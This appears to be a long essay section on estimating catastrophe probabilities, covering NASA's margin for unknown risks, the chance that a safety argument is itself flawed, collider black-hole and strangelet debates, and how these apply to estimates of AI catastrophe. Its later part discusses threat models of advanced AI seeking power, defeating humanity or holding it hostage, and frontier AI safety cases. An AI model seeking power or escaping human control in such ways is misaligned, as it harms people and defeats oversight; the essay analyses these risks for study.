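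Before the accidents, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the rockets could fail in cold weather and that foam could damage the Shuttle, but they underestimated both dangers. So the accidents weren't strictly caused by unlisted routes either, which is why Benjamin and colleagues refer to "unknown and underappreciated" risks. Their ratio covers both a catch-all for unlisted routes and a correction to the probabilities of listed ones, so an analyst who has already raised those probabilities should use a smaller ratio. The ratio also includes some errors in the underlying models, so it would overlap with a separate allowance for argument failure.

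### NASA's margin for unknown and underappreciated risks

Engineers routinely reserve extra money and weight for surprises, but they have seldom added a similar margin to their estimates of the probability of failure. In 2014, NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the true risk of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be well above the calculated risk, especially on early flights. The *NASA System Safety Handbook* (Dezfuli, Benjamin and Everett, 2014) develops guidelines for such a margin, which also appear in a paper by Benjamin and colleagues.

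Rockets provided most of the other evidence. Across launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. When a rocket failed, engineers found the cause and fixed it, and for the vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely, the failure rate halved about every 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the initial risk from all causes was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and 3 times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which used improved parts from an earlier rocket, the two risks were about equal. Most of these programs had no probabilistic assessment, so they had to infer the known risk from the pattern of failures.

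The guidelines express the margin as the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to calculated risk. The total risk is the calculated risk multiplied by one plus that ratio.

| Ratio | Total risk | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculated risk | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and risk that has leveled off | Shuttle and rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 times | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, open management, familiar technology | Early Delta flights |
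| About 2 | 3 times | New system with moderate time pressure and cost as important as safety, or greater pressure and new technology but safety ahead of cost | Early Atlas flights |
| About 4 | 5 times | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, hierarchical management | Early Shuttle flights, nuclear power |
| Up to 9 | Up to 10 times | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Early Soyuz and Molniya flights |

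Suppose engineers calculate a 1 in 500 chance of losing the crew of a new spacecraft, and the program meets the conditions for a ratio of 4. The total risk is then five times the calculated risk, or 1 in 100. Engineers can also use the ratio to set a design target. If NASA will accept a total risk of at most 1 in 150 on the first flight, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 750.

Benjamin and colleagues prefer multiplying the calculated risk by a ratio to adding a fixed amount, because work that reduces known risks often reduces unknown ones. After *Columbia*, for example, crews began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from meteoroids. The argument fails when engineers fix only the particular faults on their list, because that lowers the calculated risk but leaves the unlisted risks unchanged.

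The figures are rough, as Benjamin and colleagues say. The ratio of about 1 for the most favorable new systems is more cautious than the Delta data behind it, which showed almost no excess over the known risk.

### Applying the margin to AI

AI development shares several of the conditions that call for a large margin. The technology is new, and McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (2023), writing about aviation in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, warn that novelty can hide unknown unknowns. Developers make more capable systems partly by scaling up earlier designs, without knowing in advance everything the larger system will do. Competition puts them under time pressure. Connecting AI agents to other software, and to each other, couples them tightly, so one failure can quickly cause others. Outsiders have a harder time judging how well a company listens to staff who raise concerns.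 On these conditions alone, a ratio of 4 or more seems reasonable.

Billions of uneventful conversations with chatbots wouldn't justify a ratio of zero. A more capable model isn't an equivalent system, and most conversations offer no opportunity for a catastrophe, so they are poor evidence that the model's risk has leveled off.

NASA's ratios apply only when the calculated risk comes from a full assessment and is consistent with experience of similar systems. Benjamin and colleagues exclude assessments that knowingly leave out important sources of risk. No estimate of AI catastrophe meets both conditions, because no similar system has a long enough record.

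Multiplying the probability also stops working when the calculated risk is large. A multiplier of 5 turns 0.1% into 0.5%, but turns 30% into an impossible 150%. One way to avoid this is to multiply the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 19, which is a probability of 5/24, or about 21%.

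Another way is to treat the unlisted routes as four more independent sets of risks, each as dangerous as the listed set. If *p* is the risk calculated for the listed set, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

| Calculated risk | Multiplied by 5 | Odds multiplied by 5 | Five independent sets of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 25% | 21% | 23% |
| 30% | 150% | 68% | 83% |

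The three methods agree for small risks, which account for most of NASA's uses. At 30%, the two that give possible answers differ by 15 percentage points. Working in odds also doesn't make 5 the right multiplier. The ratio of total to known risk can be large only when the known risk is small. Soyuz and Molniya could have an initial failure rate ten times their known risk because the known risk was only about 7%. With a known risk of 30%, the ratio could not have been higher than 3.3.

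Many high estimates of AI risk also come from people who judged catastrophe as a whole, so their figures may already include a catch-all. Adding a margin makes more sense for Carlsmith's 5%, because he multiplied explicit premises. He would add a percentage point or two for other routes, so the ratio of his margin to his original estimate is only 0.2 to 0.4. The ratio is about 1 even for NASA's most favorable new systems.

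That doesn't show that Carlsmith's addition is too small. His premises are much broader than the component failures in an engineering assessment, so they should miss fewer routes. Engineers also know most of the safeguards in a machine because they designed them, whereas someone estimating AI risk may have overlooked obstacles that offset some of the missing routes. Still, anyone who chooses a ratio far below 1 should be able to explain why their list is more complete than the lists engineers made for machines they could inspect and test.

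The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Suppose engineers correctly predict an average of 0.2 serious accidents over the lifetime of each of 20 new technologies. About 18% of them, or three or four, will have at least one accident. Someone who studies only those technologies will find at least five times as many accidents as the engineers predicted for them, even though the predictions were correct.

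The Shuttle and nuclear power are well-known cases largely because of their accidents, so their ratios of 4 or so probably overstate the error in a typical assessment. The rocket data are less prone to this bias because they include launch systems with few or no failures. But most of those systems had no probabilistic assessment, so they are weaker evidence that analysts underestimated the risk than that new machines fail more often than mature ones.

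## Estimating the chance that the argument itself is wrong

A catch-all for unlisted failure routes doesn't allow for the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Allowing for that takes two more numbers. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains them with an imaginary safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion.

The report's authors can make mistakes, so their figure is only the inside-model estimate, P(X | A). The overall estimate is

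P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The second half of the formula then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, while the first half contributes about one in a billion. The overall estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. It would still be one in a million if the reported figure were zero.

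The adjustment matters most when the reported probability is tiny, because almost any value of P(X | not-A) will then exceed it. Adding 0.001 percentage points to allow for a flaw doubles an estimate of 0.001% but makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10%.

### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. Someone estimating whether an asteroid will hit Earth starts with a *theory* of gravity. She combines it with the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the planets to build a *model*, and then does the *calculations*. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the question, then

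P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The last factor doesn't need to be conditional, because people can calculate correctly with a bad model. "Good enough" is a weaker standard than "true". For example, Newton's theory of gravity isn't exactly right, but it predicts an asteroid's path well enough for many purposes.

Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat flows through rock to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His estimate failed because his theory left out the heat that radioactivity produces inside the Earth, which nobody then knew about.

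The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts who knew how much was at stake. Their theory was good, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. As a result, the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

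The engineer who studied the basement pump also had a bad model. She understood pumps and water well, but her model left out the gravity drain because she hadn't noticed it.

Calculation errors can be just as serious. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java software library went unnoticed for nine years because it caused errors only with very long lists.

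### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on arithmetic mistakes in risk assessments, so they looked at hospitals. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and 15–40% of those errors concerned the dose. Hospital staff therefore got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life could depend on it. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt they are many orders of magnitude better. They suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

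Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often whole papers are seriously flawed. Journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 articles in a large biomedical database. A 2007 analysis by Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted.

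The retraction rate is only a rough guide to P(not-A) for a particular safety report. Most published flaws would not reverse a conclusion. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, but these were mostly rounding and copying mistakes. Several experts may also check a safety report more thoroughly than reviewers check an ordinary paper. But a safety report often combines several theories in conditions where nobody has tested them, and its authors may hope for a particular answer. All these error rates come from work published in 2008 or earlier, so they are a guide to the likely order of magnitude, not the current rate.

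### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start colliding gold nuclei at record energies. Some people feared that the collisions would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb nucleus after nucleus until it had consumed the Earth.

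The traditional reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) identified a gap in this reasoning. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break apart in its next collision. A collider collides two beams head-on, so it could produce a strangelet almost at rest.

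Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy some of those stars, probably in explosions resembling supernovae. The team calculated from the number of observed supernovae that the collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of making a dangerous strangelet.

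Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the calculated limit, but it is the chance of a flaw, not a catastrophe. If a flawed argument left a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the failure term would be 3 in a billion, slightly more than the limit. Anyone who wants to rely on the limit therefore needs another reason to think a disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the argument were wrong.

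The physicists also made mistakes in explaining what their numbers meant. Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC [the collider] for 500 million years". But a risk of 2 in a billion per year would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out this error and a worse one in a separate review of the collider's safety. The reviewers had calculated, on fairly cautious assumptions, that the risk over the collider's planned ten years was at most about 1 in 10,000, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected. Checking the theory, model and calculations would not have caught either mistake, because both were made in turning a number into a claim about safety.

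Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's long survival shows such disasters to be rare. The argument overlooks an observer-selection effect, because any observers will find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are.

Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way around the problem. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their part of space. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such disasters happen to a given planet at most about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven safety review, natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in a collider, so Tegmark and Bostrom put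 the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction contained "a fundamental error". If disasters destroy existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to last long enough for observers to evolve as one that formed early. The Earth's late formation would be informative only if the disasters also prevented planets from forming, and an asteroid or a strangelet wouldn't do that. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000, which the safety review's most cautious assumptions reduce to 10.

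Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in the extended version of their paper for finding loopholes in the first version. They use the survival of other planets and old stars to limit how likely most of the dangers could be, but rely on the Earth's formation date for *vacuum decay*, in which space itself would collapse into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive.

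Ord and colleagues cite the episode as a proven flaw in an argument that was pivotal to the collider's approval. It is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw for years, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. The flaw doesn't affect Dar and colleagues' limit, because astronomers would have seen strangelets destroying other stars.

### Black holes and layers of argument

The later debate about black holes gives a better idea of how often such arguments need replacing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces its history. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction near Geneva, might make them if certain theories were right. In 2003 a safety report from CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC,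 argued that any black holes would evaporate at once through *Hawking radiation*. The next year, a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned that theory.

Johnson's claim that CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation is too strong. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate before they reached the detector's walls, though they also relied on a separate argument from cosmic rays.

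Giddings and Mangano (2008) made a more detailed case in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They first argued that black holes would evaporate almost instantly. Physicists have derived Hawking radiation in several ways, and quantum theory implies that a heavy object will decay unless some conservation law prevents it.

They then suppose that this is wrong and black holes are stable. Cosmic rays would have been making them throughout the Earth's history, usually with an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones, yet both are still here. The collider could therefore be dangerous only if black holes lost their charge. In that case, the neutral ones made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, while a collider might make slower ones that stayed.

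Finally, they suppose that black holes are stable and neutral. In the theories that allow a collider to make black holes, extra dimensions strengthen gravity at very short distances. If this effect stops within about 20 nanometers, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime. If it extends beyond about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars, that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case.

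A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail. If each had a 1% chance of failing and they were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Now suppose each still has a 1% chance of failing, but they all rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. If it is false, all three fail, so the chance of all three failing is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption wouldn't lower the chance below that.

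Giddings and Mangano's last two arguments both depend on cosmic rays having produced black holes in large numbers, although their calculation of how slowly a black hole would grow inside the Earth doesn't. They tried to reduce this weakness by assuming a mix of cosmic rays that would produce unusually few black holes.

Sharing a principle can also make arguments less likely to fail together. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process much like the one that makes it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would be evidence of safety. Analysts therefore have to check both whether arguments share a principle and what each argument would imply if that principle were false.

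Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied the same problem in software engineering. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* modeled a safety claim supported by tests that a program never failed and a proof that the program matched its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second support cut the remaining doubt to a third, a much smaller reduction than multiplying two small independent doubts would give. An error in the specification could invalidate the proof and also mislead whoever decides what counts as a failed test.

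They also found cases in which an entirely favorable second argument lowers confidence in the claim, so favorable results don't always reinforce each other. They can't tell from their model whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

### How small the failure term would have to be

Ord and colleagues calculated what someone would have to believe to find the LHC's risk acceptable. Destroying the Earth in 2008 would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. The failure term alone must be smaller than that:

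P(X | not-A) × P(not-A) < 0.00000015.

P(X | not-A) must be below 0.15% if the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and below 0.015% if that chance is 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations, but they think it too bold to assume a value below 0.15% without a substantial argument. They conclude that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

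Whether 0.15% is too low depends on what has failed. If A means that the whole argument is correct, a single error is enough for not-A, and most single errors would leave the Earth as safe as before. An arithmetic slip in the white-dwarf calculation, for example, wouldn't make black holes stable. If A means that at least one of the three layers holds, not-A requires much of established physics to be wrong. P(not-A) should then be smaller, but nobody has much basis for guessing what would happen in such a world. An analyst has to use the same meaning of A for both numbers. Otherwise she might combine a high chance of some minor error with a high chance of disaster that makes sense only if all three layers have failed.

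The choice of 1,000 deaths also matters. Kent argued that consistency with policy on radiation hazards would require a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, P(X | not-A) would then have to be below 1 in 100 billion, which seems very hard to justify.

### A worst-case bound from software safety

An analyst who has no idea what value to give P(X | not-A) can assume the worst and set it to 1. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive the resulting limit for safety-critical software. Suppose an expert believes that a system's chance of failing when needed is below *y*, but has a doubt *x* about that claim. In the worst case, the chance is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and the system is certain to fail if it is false. The overall chance of failure is then at most

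(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

If there is a 1% chance that the argument for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of failure is at most 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1%. The 1% doubt contributes ten times as much to this limit as the claimed failure rate.

| Doubt about the claim | Limit if the claim is 1 in 1,000 | Limit if the claim is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
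| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, making its claim a thousand times stronger barely changes the limit on the risk. The engineers would do better to gather more evidence for the weaker claim.

The limit can be very pessimistic, because a system that misses its target usually doesn't fail every time. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 uses, and their judgments implied an average failure rate of about 1%. The worst-case formula gives 10.9% for the same level of confidence, roughly ten times as much.

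Engineers can lower the limit by adding a weaker backup claim that would hold even if their main claim were wrong, as Strigini (2025) recommends. Suppose they are 99% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10 million, and 99.99% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. The worst-case limit is then about 0.01%, compared with 1% for the main claim alone. If they were certain of the main claim, the backup would not lower the limit.

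### Two objections

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two tiny risks cancel out. This reasoning also suggests that, to estimate P(X | not-A), the analyst should ask whether there is a believable route to the catastrophe that would remain open if the argument against it failed, as there was for strangelets.

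*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry about AI, that a large enough imagined disaster could justify banning anything. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This avoids the problem of multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, but it doesn't show that those probabilities are right.

Critics can also apply the method to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which might be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this and work out what would follow. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the corrected estimate of one in a million is right. The weighted average is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

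### Arguments about AI

An argument about AI catastrophe is far more likely to fail than a physicist's calculation. The theories behind the collider arguments had passed many experimental tests, and observations of stars provided an independent check. Carlsmith's argument depends on claims about how systems more capable than any person would behave, which nobody has been able to test on such systems. His premises also use terms, such as "seek power", that are less precise than the quantities in a physics equation, so two people can accept the same premise but understand it differently.

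His arithmetic is easy to check, so nearly all the doubt concerns the theory and the model. An analyst might give an 80% chance that it is useful to think of advanced AI systems as planning in pursuit of objectives, and a 75% chance that, if so, the six premises describe the problem well enough. P(A) would then be 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, leaving a 40% chance of argument failure, which is 400 times the 1 in 1,000 from the imaginary safety report. These inputs are only illustrations, but to get argument failure down to 1%, she would need to be at least 99% sure of each. That is hard to defend while experts disagree about whether advanced AI is better understood as a tool or as an agent.

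This disagreement is evidence about P(not-A). If she gives the agent view a 70% chance of being right, an argument that depends on it has at least a 30% chance of failing. When people disagree only about the numbers within a model, P(not-A) should stay the same. Soares and Carlsmith, for example, gave the premises very different probabilities, so someone who finds Soares's figures more convincing should change only those probabilities.

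Smaller and more common events can also test an argument. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a method that predicts catastrophes also predicts the right number of minor accidents. An argument that very capable systems will seek power might imply that today's systems sometimes do so in tests. Before looking at the results, the analyst should write down what both the argument and the tool view predict, because a result that both predict can't help her choose between them. A successful prediction about today's systems would support the early steps of the argument much more than it would support the claim that humanity would permanently lose control.

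She can also look at the argument's history. If its supporters have replaced several premises while always reaching the same conclusion, they may have chosen the conclusion first. Johnson criticizes the LHC's safety reviews on these grounds, and quotes John Ellis, who worked on one of them, calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter, so there can be a good reason for the pattern. The same check applies to arguments that AI is dangerous and arguments that it is safe.

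Independent criticism helps most when the critics are trying to prove the argument wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent proposed that one group make the case for safety while another looks for flaws in it. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar exchange, repeated several times, and think such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems optimistic for AI, because critics can quickly find a wrong number or a missing step but can't replace experiments that nobody has done.

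AI companies that claim a low risk face the same difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a fragment of a safety case and combines the doubts about its parts. One cautious method adds them up, so an analyst who wants 95% confidence in the conclusion can allow no more than 5% doubt in total. If one claim accounts for all 5%, she has to be certain of everything else. With 20 equally doubtful claims, she would need 99.75% confidence in each, and a full safety case is much larger than the fragment.

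Adding the doubts gives a minimum level of confidence, which can be far too low. If each of 20 claims has 5% doubt, the doubts add up to 100%, so the minimum is zero. The chance that all 20 claims are true is 36% if the doubts are independent, and could be as high as 95% if they all come from the same source. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites an earlier conclusion by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that reliable absolute probabilities may often be unattainable in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a new method for calculating them, based on how a safety case divides its claims into smaller ones.

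Whichever method the analyst uses, P(not-A) can easily overlap with a catch-all, as Castle Bravo shows. The designers' mistake was to leave one reaction off a list, yet Ord and colleagues call it a model failure. If she has already added a margin for unlisted routes, P(not-A) should cover only the failures that a longer list wouldn't have fixed.

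## Whether unknown unknowns raise an estimate or pull it toward the middle

Knowing how likely an argument is to fail doesn't tell an analyst which way to move her estimate. Subtracting the inside-model estimate from both sides of the formula for the overall estimate gives the correction:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not-A) × [P(X | not-A) − P(X | A)].

Allowing for the chance that an argument fails raises the estimate if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument fails than when it holds, and lowers it if the catastrophe is less likely. Suppose an argument has a 20% chance of failing, and the catastrophe would have a 20% chance of happening if the argument failed.

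| Inside-model estimate | Overall estimate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | +3.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 95% | 80% | −15 |

Each estimate moves a fifth of the way toward 20%. Doubt about the argument pulls an estimate toward the middle only if P(X | not-A), the probability of X if the argument fails, is near the middle.

People who disagree about the direction therefore disagree mainly about P(X | not-A). One example combines Carlsmith's 5% estimate with an illustrative 40% chance that his argument fails.

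| Probability if the argument fails | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 95% | 41% |

The estimate would fall only to 3% if catastrophe were impossible whenever the argument failed, but it would rise to 43% if catastrophe were certain in that case. A low estimate has much more room to rise than to fall, and the opposite is true of a high one.

### Missing routes add to the total

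Many people who expect unknown unknowns to raise an estimate are thinking of unlisted failure routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In January 2026, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog objected to their near-certainty in a review posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. Max Harms, who works with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the reviewer's numbers in a reply.

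The reviewer named five things that could prevent catastrophe and estimated each one's chance of succeeding if the earlier ones had failed. Humanity might never build such systems (10%). Ordinary training might make them safe (70%). More advanced methods might make them safe if ordinary training doesn't (70%). People might catch dangerous systems in time and ban them (60%). The systems might be unable to defeat humanity (20%). The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

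Harms points to routes that these stages leave out or cover poorly. Someone could use an obedient system to commit an atrocity, a danger the reviewer had separately put at 8%. One hostile system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were safe. People could also lose control gradually as AI outcompeted them. Harms adds that humans could lose power in many ways, and that nobody should assume they have found them all. If the 8% doesn't overlap with the 2.6%, the total is already 10.6%, about four times the figure for the listed stages.

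The reviewer may also have missed obstacles. A sixth safeguard that worked in half of the remaining cases would cut the estimate from 2.6% to 1.3%. But missing obstacles can lower a 2.6% estimate by at most 2.6 percentage points, whereas a single missing route could add several. At 95%, missing routes can add at most 5 points, and missing obstacles could remove far more. Raising the estimate is therefore a good answer when the estimate is low and the model is sound but the list of routes is short. This is a reason to add a catch-all for unlisted routes, but it doesn't settle what to do about argument failure.

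### Doubt leads back to the prior

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, considers arguments that may be wrong altogether. He imagines a model from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight that gives an incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. A reader who knows nothing else about the race should be much less confident than that, because programmers write bugs, political scientists build flawed models, and website staff mix up the candidates, all more often than once in a billion times.

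Alexander argues that any weakness in the model's information should leave the reader closer to 50%, even if a mistake is as likely to have made the model's figure too low as too high. She started at 50%, and only that information moved her away from it. He compares the model to a person who hallucinates an angel announcing the same odds. Nobody would accept the angel's figure just because it could be wrong in either direction.

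If the reader is 99% sure that the model is sound, and would give the incumbent a 50% chance if it were not, her overall estimate is 99.5%. Alexander notes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time, and using 90% instead of 50% raises her estimate to 99.9%. This change of prior cuts the chance of an upset by a factor of five, from 0.5% to 0.1%.

Alexander makes an exception for lotteries. If Bob is one of a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works shouldn't change that. The draw might be crooked, but it is no more likely to favor Bob than anyone else. In the formula, P(X | not-A) equals P(X | A), so the correction is zero. But he notes that the organizer might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning and has a probability above one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's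 chance.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist calculation that put the odds against a living cell forming by chance at 10^4,478,296 to 1. He thinks the arithmetic was probably right. But the calculation's author assumed that a cell's parts would have had to come together completely at random, and did not allow for the possibility that life began in some other way.

Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an arbitrary estimate as raise it, and that it will lower an extremely high one. It raises the estimates they discuss only because those are so low. Their 10% estimate barely changed because the failure term in that example was only about one in 100,000. With a 40% chance that the argument fails, a 10% estimate would rise to 26% if failure of the argument meant a 50% chance of catastrophe.

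Using the prior as P(X | not-A) is safest when the argument was the analyst's only evidence. A reader who distrusts FiveThirtyEight's model but has seen the polls should fall back on the polls rather than the prior. With AI, it is hard to say what the analyst should fall back on.

### Inferring safety from ignorance

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that radical uncertainty should make people less impressed by arguments for AI catastrophe. He wrote in 2023 that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. A catastrophe is possible, but so are many other distant futures. He also thinks that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue, because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how a future society would hold together.

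In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander describes the fallacy of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. If astronomers spotted an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't make the ship safe.

Alexander then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so people should keep to that low *base rate* (the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases) unless they have strong evidence against it. But it isn't clear which cases are similar. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none killed everyone. Alexander counters that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*,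 and that the earlier species died out every time.

Laplace's *rule of succession* turns such records into probabilities by adding one to the number of times something has happened, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first by the second. A hundred harmless inventions give 1/102, or about 1%, and twelve extinctions out of twelve give 13/14, or about 93%. If the argument has a 40% chance of failing, using these figures as P(X | not-A) would turn Carlsmith's 5% into 3.4% or 40%, respectively.

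Neither comparison is close, because earlier inventions couldn't make plans and earlier species didn't design or test their successors. Some of those species may also have disappeared by evolving into the later ones. Alexander is pointing out that anyone who relies on a base rate has to argue for it, and isn't defending his own. Still, giving the successor-species comparison even a little weight raises the estimate considerably. With 90% of the weight on inventions and 10% on successor species, P(X | not-A) is about 10%, ten times the figure from inventions alone.

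Another interpretation is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls that when the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, doctors found no studies of whether it spread between people and announced that there was no evidence of such spread. They had no evidence against it either, and the virus turned out to spread easily.

Cowen's point that destruction is easy to describe is a better argument than the fallacy, and Alexander doesn't answer it. If people think of failure routes more readily than safeguards, their inside-model estimates will be too high. But this is a claim about bias, so it needs evidence that the bias exists and affects the estimate in question, and ignorance about the future isn't evidence of either.

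### Even odds, and how to divide the outcomes

Alexander also considers giving human extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of, say, 100 possible outcomes. The aliens might instead want to study people, convert them to a religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. This method makes the estimate depend on how many outcomes someone lists, so adding another 100 would halve it without any new information about the ship.

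This reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favor any of them. Alexander argues that someone with no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic" should give the statement a 50% probability, and that she needs a reason for any other number. By that reasoning, total uncertainty about AI pulls the estimate toward 50%. Alexander's own estimate of extinction from AI was 33%. He used the 50% figure to challenge Cowen, who claimed to be radically uncertain but treated the risk as remote.

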